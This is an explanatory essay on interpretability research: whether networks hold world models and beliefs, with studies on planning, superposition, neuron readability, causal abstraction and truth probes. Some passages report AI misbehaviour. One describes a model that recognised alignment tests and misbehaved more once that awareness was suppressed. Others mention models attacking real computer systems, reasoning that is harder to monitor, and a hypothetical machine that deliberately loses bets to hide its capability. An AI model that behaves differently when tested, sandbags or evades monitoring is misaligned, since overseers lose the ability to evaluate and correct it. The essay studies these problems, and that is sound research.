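In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained on the game represents its own moves about 50 steps in advance. The network had learned by trial and error, without being given a rule for how boxes move.

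Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how it plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, which are grids of numbers the same size as the board. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box right when the box gets there. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. Wiping what these channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. (Wiping a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%.)

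The network builds a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target, a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. If two routes are equally good, the slightly more active one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression in one such puzzle, both routes stayed active. Making a plan requires information about how the world works, even though the plan itself isn't a belief about the current board. For example, the weights that extend a path encode where a box ends up after a push.

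Earlier researchers had found the same plans with linear probes. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the network choose a different move by editing its plan, either directly in the channels or through a probe. For the player's own moves, direct editing succeeded 53.2% of the time and editing through a probe 20.7%. For boxes the gap was small, 86.3% against 82.5%. The comparison shows that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan as well as to those that encoded it.

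### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking one move at a time is a weak test, because a program can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking anything. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, because no column is full until late in the game.

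They proposed looking at whole continuations instead. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, they can take the same onward routes. A network with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations after both routes. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using three kinds of route, and scored each network from 0 to 1 on this test.

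| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe recovers the intersection | Same place, same continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 |

The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but its routes often failed after detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%. They also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some streets on it were labelled "northwest" but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers.

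Two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks performed differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced it off its preferred moves. Random games reach strange positions that experts avoid. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the different results by saying that a network learns the structure of the world only as far as its training data require.

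Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) requires only an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, and by that standard all three taxi networks do quite well. A stricter standard, which *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes, requires the world model to be coherent, to affect the output and to work in new situations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for legal sequences of moves that would lead game-playing networks to make an illegal one, and found some for every training method it tested. The board states its probes decoded also seemed mostly unrelated to the networks' moves, so Li and colleagues' success with interventions doesn't automatically extend to other networks.

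Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside the random-walk taxi network and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. They could recognise 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. For nearly every intersection they could test, there was at least one route on which they could make the network act as if the taxi were at that intersection, next to its destination, and choose the turn that led to the destination. The network also represented the streets between intersections. When they inserted an intersection into the activations and gave the network a turn, the correct next intersection gained the most strength in 76.6% of cases. A separate "compass" represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still makes legal turns but has trouble getting the taxi to distant places.

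Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to errors in how the network tracks the taxi's location. The network represents 4,516 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap. In training, routes began nine moves from their destination, but in the test that produced the strange map, the typical distance was 32. Late in a long route, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and an overlapping one can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

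They also re-examined Vafa and colleagues' continuation test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the activations encoded the same, correct intersection for both routes, even though 94 of those pairs failed the test. In those 94 pairs, the error arose after the network had correctly represented where the routes ended. A map drawn from a network's mistakes can therefore be a poor guide to what it represents. But the network still makes those mistakes, and the random-walk network was already the best of the three on Vafa and colleagues' test, so its good internal map doesn't show that the other two have good maps.

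### Kepler without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law of gravity. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best match was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses, which doesn't involve distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula, and none of these was Newton's.

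Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the tokens for neighbouring positions started out no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token with an R² of only 0.86, which was too imprecise for the network to calculate distances reliably.

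Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little noise added during training. A network given the last 100 positions represented the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, using Kepler's description of the orbit with little need for Newton's.

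A researcher who had probed only for force might have concluded that this network had no good model of the orbit. Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so they showed that the force or the ellipse can be read from the activations, but not that the predictions depend on it.

### Testing the methods on a known system

Researchers can also check their methods by applying them to a system that people already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games, and analysed it as neuroscientists analyse brains. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game. These belonged to circuits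 for basic operations such as addition, which aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that some were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, even though those transistors did not directly control it. The analyses did not reveal how the chip is organised, with transistors forming adders and registers that carry out a program's instructions. Editing the Othello network was a more demanding test than disabling a transistor, because Li and colleagues had to predict which moves would become legal, not just that something would change.

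Compiled networks allow a closer check. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers therefore know where in the network each step of the program happens and can check whether a method finds it. Trained networks are much less tidy, however, so a method that works on compiled networks may still fail on them.

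A network can also be hard to read when a person has chosen its weights. Shai and colleagues' 2024 paper cites a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand for the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them. The transformer predicts that process perfectly, but its activations don't represent the ideal observer's credences linearly. Someone who ran only the linear fit that worked on the trained network could wrongly conclude that the hand-built one doesn't retain information about earlier bits.

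## Whether the reasoning for written programs carries over to large networks

An engineer can check how confident the door robot is by reading one number. A language model with 70 billion weights might have 80 layers that each output 8,192 numbers for every token, or 655,360 numbers per token in total. A long conversation of 10,000 tokens would produce about 6.6 billion numbers, and reading them at one per second without a break would take 208 years. The total excludes the intermediate results inside each layer.

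The numbers in a large network have no labels, which is a bigger problem than how many there are, because software can scan billions of them quickly. A programmer's labels can mislead, but they suggest where to start. Without them, a researcher can't assume that the model stores a belief about the door, if it has one, in a single number.

### More concepts than numbers

A network can represent a concept as a pattern across many numbers, which researchers call distributed coding. The Othello network did this, so Nanda and colleagues had to add a list of numbers to its activations to change a disc's owner. If the patterns overlap, the network can represent more concepts than it has numbers. This is called superposition.

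For example, suppose a tiny network has two activations and represents "door" as (1, 0), "rain" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "dog" as (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a concept is present, we multiply the two activations by the matching numbers in its pattern and add the results. If the text mentions only a door, the activations are (1, 0). "Door" then scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so we get the right answer if we ignore negative scores. If the text mentions a door and rain, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). "Door" and "rain" both score 0.5 and "dog" scores −1, so ignoring negative scores still gives the right answer. But if the text mentions all three, the patterns cancel to (0, 0), which is the same as if it mentioned none of them. Superposition therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together.

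It also makes single numbers hard to interpret. In this example, the first activation is −0.5 for both rain and dogs. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, gave a real example from Inception v1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. (In a language model, neurons are the units of the small network inside each layer. Each computes one activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the token's list.)

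Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers train it to keep both the rebuilding error and the number of nonzero entries low. For the tiny network above, it should learn three entries, or features, one each for doors, rain and dogs. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for, so researchers have to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it. (Natural language autoencoders, a more recent tool, describe activations in sentences.)

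Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues report that the method is good at revealing things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used it to show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and to help extract a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. But the reconstructed activations still differ significantly from the originals, and the team sees no sign that the error will go away. The team had also predicted that a probe built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same work, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders perform worse than simpler methods such as linear probes when researchers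 already know which concept they want to detect.

Autoencoders are better for finding beliefs a model might have than for testing whether it has a particular one. A belief could be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so not finding a matching feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the belief.

### Single neurons are easier to read than researchers thought

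*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) is the most prominent challenge to the idea that networks are tangled in this way. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples of superposition but now thinks that researchers, including himself, misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he argues that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape found in both.

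Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and could then interpret 99–100% of those neurons. In the language model Qwen3-32B, each neuron has two "poles" because its activation can be positive or negative. Preliminary audits suggested that about 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

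These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata thinks many neurons branch out into related concepts like this, and calls the 90% figure a rough indication.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran a stricter test by using descriptions of neurons to predict when the neurons would activate. AI agents wrote the descriptions for neurons in another Qwen model. A second model, given only a description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions weren't just made to fit old examples.

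Researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to get a compact description of a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description in terms of neurons is as sparse as one in terms of the autoencoders' features.

In related work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

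That neuron's function is easy to state, but the neuron isn't itself a belief that John wrote the Gospel. If the model has that belief, the belief must also involve whatever activates the neuron when the question is about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Because these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, Shone and Dunlap concluded that facts are distributed but still readable.

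It is much less clear that readable neurons add up to an explanation of complex behaviour. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss and counted how many neurons 23 models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher could have a good description of each neuron and still not know how they combine to produce the next word. Similarly, knowing what each of the 3,510 transistors in the 6502 chip does wouldn't tell an engineer how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

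According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire research but points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to models whose architecture is secret.

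### Why two laboratories narrowed their aims

Complete reverse engineering would give researchers something like a network's source code. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind had been working towards this, but announced in December 2025 that they would concentrate on narrower problems whose solutions they could test. They were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour they now cared about, in which large models reason at length and use software tools over many steps.

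One obstacle they list is self-repair. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the output hardly changes even though the disabled part normally contributes to it. The door program with a backup counter had the same problem, but an engineer could find that counter by reading the code.

Their main example of a narrower problem concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. It had become good at recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested real use. When they subtracted the difference from the activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't need to understand most of the network to do this, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this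 method. The result doesn't establish that they removed the model's belief that it was being tested because, as the DeepMind team notes, it is hard to show that a change in behaviour comes from reduced evaluation awareness and isn't a side effect of the edit.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have taken harmful actions, such as attacks on real computer systems, and finding out why often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

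Black-box evidence may also be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. White-box evidence is therefore becoming more important, even though fully explaining a model's internals is no longer the main aim of either laboratory.

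### How a rock could run any program

Even if researchers overcame all these practical difficulties and could describe every neuron, they would still need a rule for translating the network's states into beliefs. Without restrictions on that rule, they could find almost any belief in almost anything.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic version of this argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a machine with two states goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A over seven minutes. A rock's exact physical state keeps changing and never repeats, so we can call its states in those seven minutes r1 to r7. If we define A as "r1, r3, r5 or r7" and B as "r2, r4 or r6", the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine. We could also give the rock credences about a door. If r1 means 0.5, r2 means 0.8 and r3 means 0.941, the rock has updated on two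 "open" readings just as program A would.

In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), David Chalmers replied that this translation covers only what the rock happened to do. Program A would have responded differently if the second reading had been "closed", but the translation doesn't specify what the rock would have done. Chalmers therefore required a translation to hold for states and inputs that could have occurred but didn't. He found that this wasn't enough, because an object with little more than a clock and a dial could still count as running any machine that takes no input. He therefore also required the machine's state to consist of several variables, each matched to a separate part of the object, and the object to behave correctly for every combination of their values. A rock has no parts that meet this condition for an arbitrary program.

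### Finding an algorithm in a network that can't use it

Researchers apply a similar standard to neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. One aim is to help researchers avoid explanations that are unrelated to what happens inside a model. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

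Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this standard with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for the task records in a single internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

To check whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on a second sentence, in which the person named first is the giver. From this run, they copy the part of the activations that supposedly contains the variable into the first run. If they have found the right part, the network should now answer "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

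They also need a way to find the right part, such as an alignment map. This is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. Like a probe, it can be linear or nonlinear.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task, under a few conditions:

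- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. The second means that a sufficiently complicated map can recover the network's exact input from its activations. The map can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input itself, and the third assumption ensures that some activations make the network give that answer.

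The experiments show that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned the task, even after full training. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm nevertheless matched models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random. A model with random weights has learned nothing about givers and receivers, so the credit belongs to the map. (One algorithm in a different task stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the nonlinear map was too small, not that the network lacked the information.)

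Researchers could require the map to be simple, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. We can learn something about a network from how complex the map has to be. With linear maps, the algorithm came close to a perfect match only after the largest model had been fully trained, and the nonlinear maps could also be simpler later in training. But if researchers accept only linear maps, they will miss anything a network represents nonlinearly, just as a linear fit failed to find the credences in the hand-built transformer.

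A map should also work for interventions that differ from those used to fit it. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples, but these had the same form as the training examples. A map fitted to sentences about giving would be more convincing if it also predicted what happens when researchers change who gives in a story and then ask who has the mango. The Othello edits were persuasive partly because they worked on boards that can't arise in a real game.

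### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is 1. The two methods always give the same output but have different intermediate steps. If the network uses the first method, some part of it represents whether both inputs are 1, but if it uses the second, it may have no such part.

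Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network that match it. They tested only two algorithms, and both passed the swapping test perfectly, with 159 perfect matches in total. Most of these matches are incompatible as explanations, because they differ on which steps the network performs or where.

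Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the two inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions. This reduction gives some hope for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. However, a bigger network that had learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

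Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the explanation with the fewest parts couldn't single out one explanation, and they ask whether we should really reject a completely different account because it involves one more neuron. A more promising requirement is that an explanation account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Finding that a circuit can compute XOR alone doesn't show that the full network relies on it, since the other 84 circuits can do the same.

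Some researchers may accept several explanations if all of them predict what the network will do, and Dennett and Davidson could too. But explanations that agree on every case tested so far may disagree on new ones. If one explanation of a chatbot includes a belief that it is being tested and another doesn't, a safety researcher has a practical reason to keep looking for an experiment that could tell them apart.

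### Defining knowledge from the inside

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, looked for a definition of what it means for knowledge to accumulate in part of the world that doesn't require choosing a translation by hand. He wanted to be able to tell, for example, whether a robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly built a detailed model of human psychology, since its owner might then want to switch it off. He didn't want to rely on what the machine says or how it bets, because a deceptive machine might lose a bet on purpose to seem less intelligent. He considered four definitions and rejected all of them.

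Resemblance is the simplest explanation of how part of a network represents something, but it doesn't cover every case. A paper map resembles a coastline, but a computer can store the same map as zeros and ones, which look nothing like the coastline.

Another definition uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all doors are open, someone who hasn't checked a door lacks 1 bit of information about whether it is open. After one reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time, they still lack −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits, so the reading carries 0.28 bits about the door. This definition doesn't require one thing to resemble the other, but it is far too broad. Even a rock gains a lot of information about human affairs when light that has bounced off people hits it and changes some of its electrons.

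Flint then tried counting only information at a digital level. A computer has such a level because engineers can predict how its zeros and ones will change without knowing what each electron is doing. This rules out the rock, but a video camera that records all day would count as knowing more than a person, even though the person is much better at using what they see.

Under Flint's last definition, a system gains knowledge when its actions become better suited to its particular surroundings. This excludes the camera, but it also excludes a ship that maps a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the map. Flint thinks the ship had knowledge and lost it when it sank. Similarly, he would worry about the vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology even if the machine never acted on it.

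He was looking for information that is ready to act on. Videos of people contain the raw material for a model of human psychology, but they would worry him less than the model itself. The commenter duck_master suggested requiring a representation simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. That would exclude a computer that stores everything it sees in scrambled codes that nobody can feasibly reverse. But this requirement, like the limit on alignment maps, leaves "simple enough" undefined.

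### Which conditions researchers can still test

In the door program, `p_open` passed three checks: it was linked to evidence, it was linked to action, and nothing else did the same job. In a large network, researchers can test the link to evidence if they know the ground truth. They can change a fact in the input and see whether the supposed representation changes too, then change only the wording and see whether it stays the same.

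Researchers can also test the link to action by editing the representation and predicting how the model will behave. Neurons are reasonable targets for such edits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, although they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. For either link, researchers should choose a simple map in advance and test it on cases unlike those they used to fit it. Even then, a successful edit shows only that the representation can affect the model's behaviour, and several incompatible explanations may predict the same effect.

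Nobody can fully rule out that another part of a large network does the same job. Testing every pair of the 655,360 layer outputs for a single token would take about 215 billion runs, and a backup might involve thousands of these numbers rather than two. Because other parts of the network can compensate for an edit, which is called self-repair, an edit that has no effect doesn't show that the representation was irrelevant.

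Researchers also can't yet show that a large network lacks a belief. Anyone can read the last-seen robot's rule and lists and confirm that they contain nothing about human psychology. If a large language model controlled Flint's vacuum cleaner, researchers might find a model of human psychology inside it, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that it was absent.

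## Measuring belief from a large model's activations

Researchers can test whether a language model's activations differ between true and false sentences, though they can't read its beliefs from any single activation. The usual tool for this test is a truth probe. Researchers run many sentences labelled true or false through the model and record the activations at or near the end of each one, since activations at earlier tokens can't reflect the whole sentence. They then train the probe to predict the labels from those activations alone.

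Imagine a model with only two activations, and a linear probe that has learned the weights 2 and −1 and the offset −0.5. "Paris is in France" produces the activations (1.2, 0.4), so its score is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the score, turns this into a probability of 0.82, and the probe classifies the sentence as true. Researchers call the direction defined by the weights, (2, −1), a truth direction, because adding a positive multiple of it to the activations raises the score.

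Suppose "Paris is not in France" produces (1.1, 0.5). The score is 1.2 and the probability that the sentence is true is 0.77, although it is false. If the probe generally makes this mistake on negated sentences, it has learned something other than truth. It may have learned whether a city and a country belong together, which gives the right answer for every sentence without a "not".

### Two early methods and the word "not"

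For their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook with 6.7 billion weights. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. One of the false statements was "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it wasn't relying on something specific to a subject. The probes did fairly well on the subjects left out of their training.

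Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If *p* is the probe's output for the first sentence and *q* its output for the second, training minimises

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but it also means that the outputs aren't credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have one of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme answers however unsure the model is.

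Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a sentence as true while answering that it was false. But the probes were only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. They first confirmed that Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe worked on ordinary scientific statements. Then they tried it on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

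| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes still did little better than chance, even though the extra training included the un-negated facts and 550 negated sentences about companies. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated sentence only when it was wrong about the original, so it would be about 18% accurate. These probes weren't just ignoring "not", but they hadn't learned to track truth either.

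Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the penalty doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers can swap the ends. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect "not", which satisfies the formula almost perfectly. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, but the same adjustment failed here.

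### Truth directions that survive negation

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found linear truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. Even so, the direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" seemed to differ from the direction for their negated versions. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024: the model represents truth along two directions at once. The general direction separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain a "not". The polarity direction does so for ordinary sentences but reverses for negated ones. With made-up values of 1 and −1:

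| Sentence | General | Polarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of sentence, the two directions always agree, so the data don't determine which one the probe should use. A probe that adds them classifies every training sentence correctly but can't distinguish the two negated sentences. Including negated sentences in the training data lets researchers isolate the general direction.

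*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the relative importance of the two directions changes across a model's layers. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction.

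This has a large effect on probes. Poulis and colleagues measured how often a probe rated a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. Probes trained on plain city facts in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 1 on other plain facts but close to 0 on negated ones, where they nearly always rated false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both.

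The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found that probes generalised well across simple logical changes to a sentence, but less well to harder sets of questions.

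### Four standards for a belief

After their negative results, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. People attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it succeeds, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Researchers test accuracy on labelled facts, and nearly all of the probes above pass on plain sentences. But researchers can only label settled questions, where the true statements are nearly the same as the ones that are true and easy to verify online, or the ones that scientists accept. A probe could detect one of those properties instead of truth, and the difference would matter most on questions that researchers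 can't label, such as whether a new economic policy will work.

Researchers also learn little about a model's credences from true/false labels. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested describing a game of chance to the model, such as drawing a ball from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones. Researchers could then label "The ball drawn is purple" with 0.4 and see whether a probe can recover that number.

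Coherence means that the readings are logically consistent with each other. If a sentence gets 0.9, its negation should get about 0.1, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without labels. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The two early methods failed this test on negations. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on single facts did well on negated facts and on pairs joined by "and" if the activations came from a late enough layer.

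However, coherence alone can't show that a probe tracks truth. The probability that a sentence is true and widely believed, and the probability that it is false or not widely believed, also add up to 1. The same holds if "widely believed" is replaced with any other property. A probe that tracked popular truths could therefore be as coherent as one that tracked truth.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for every subject. Without it, a probe trained on cities would be useless for checking what a model believes about a job candidate. Researchers test for uniformity by training a probe in one domain and using it in another, and the results so far are mixed. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can judge by checking each city in turn. On lists of five cities, where the model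 has to count, the probe scored 0.57, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained much information about which sentences were true, but the first probe's direction missed most of it.

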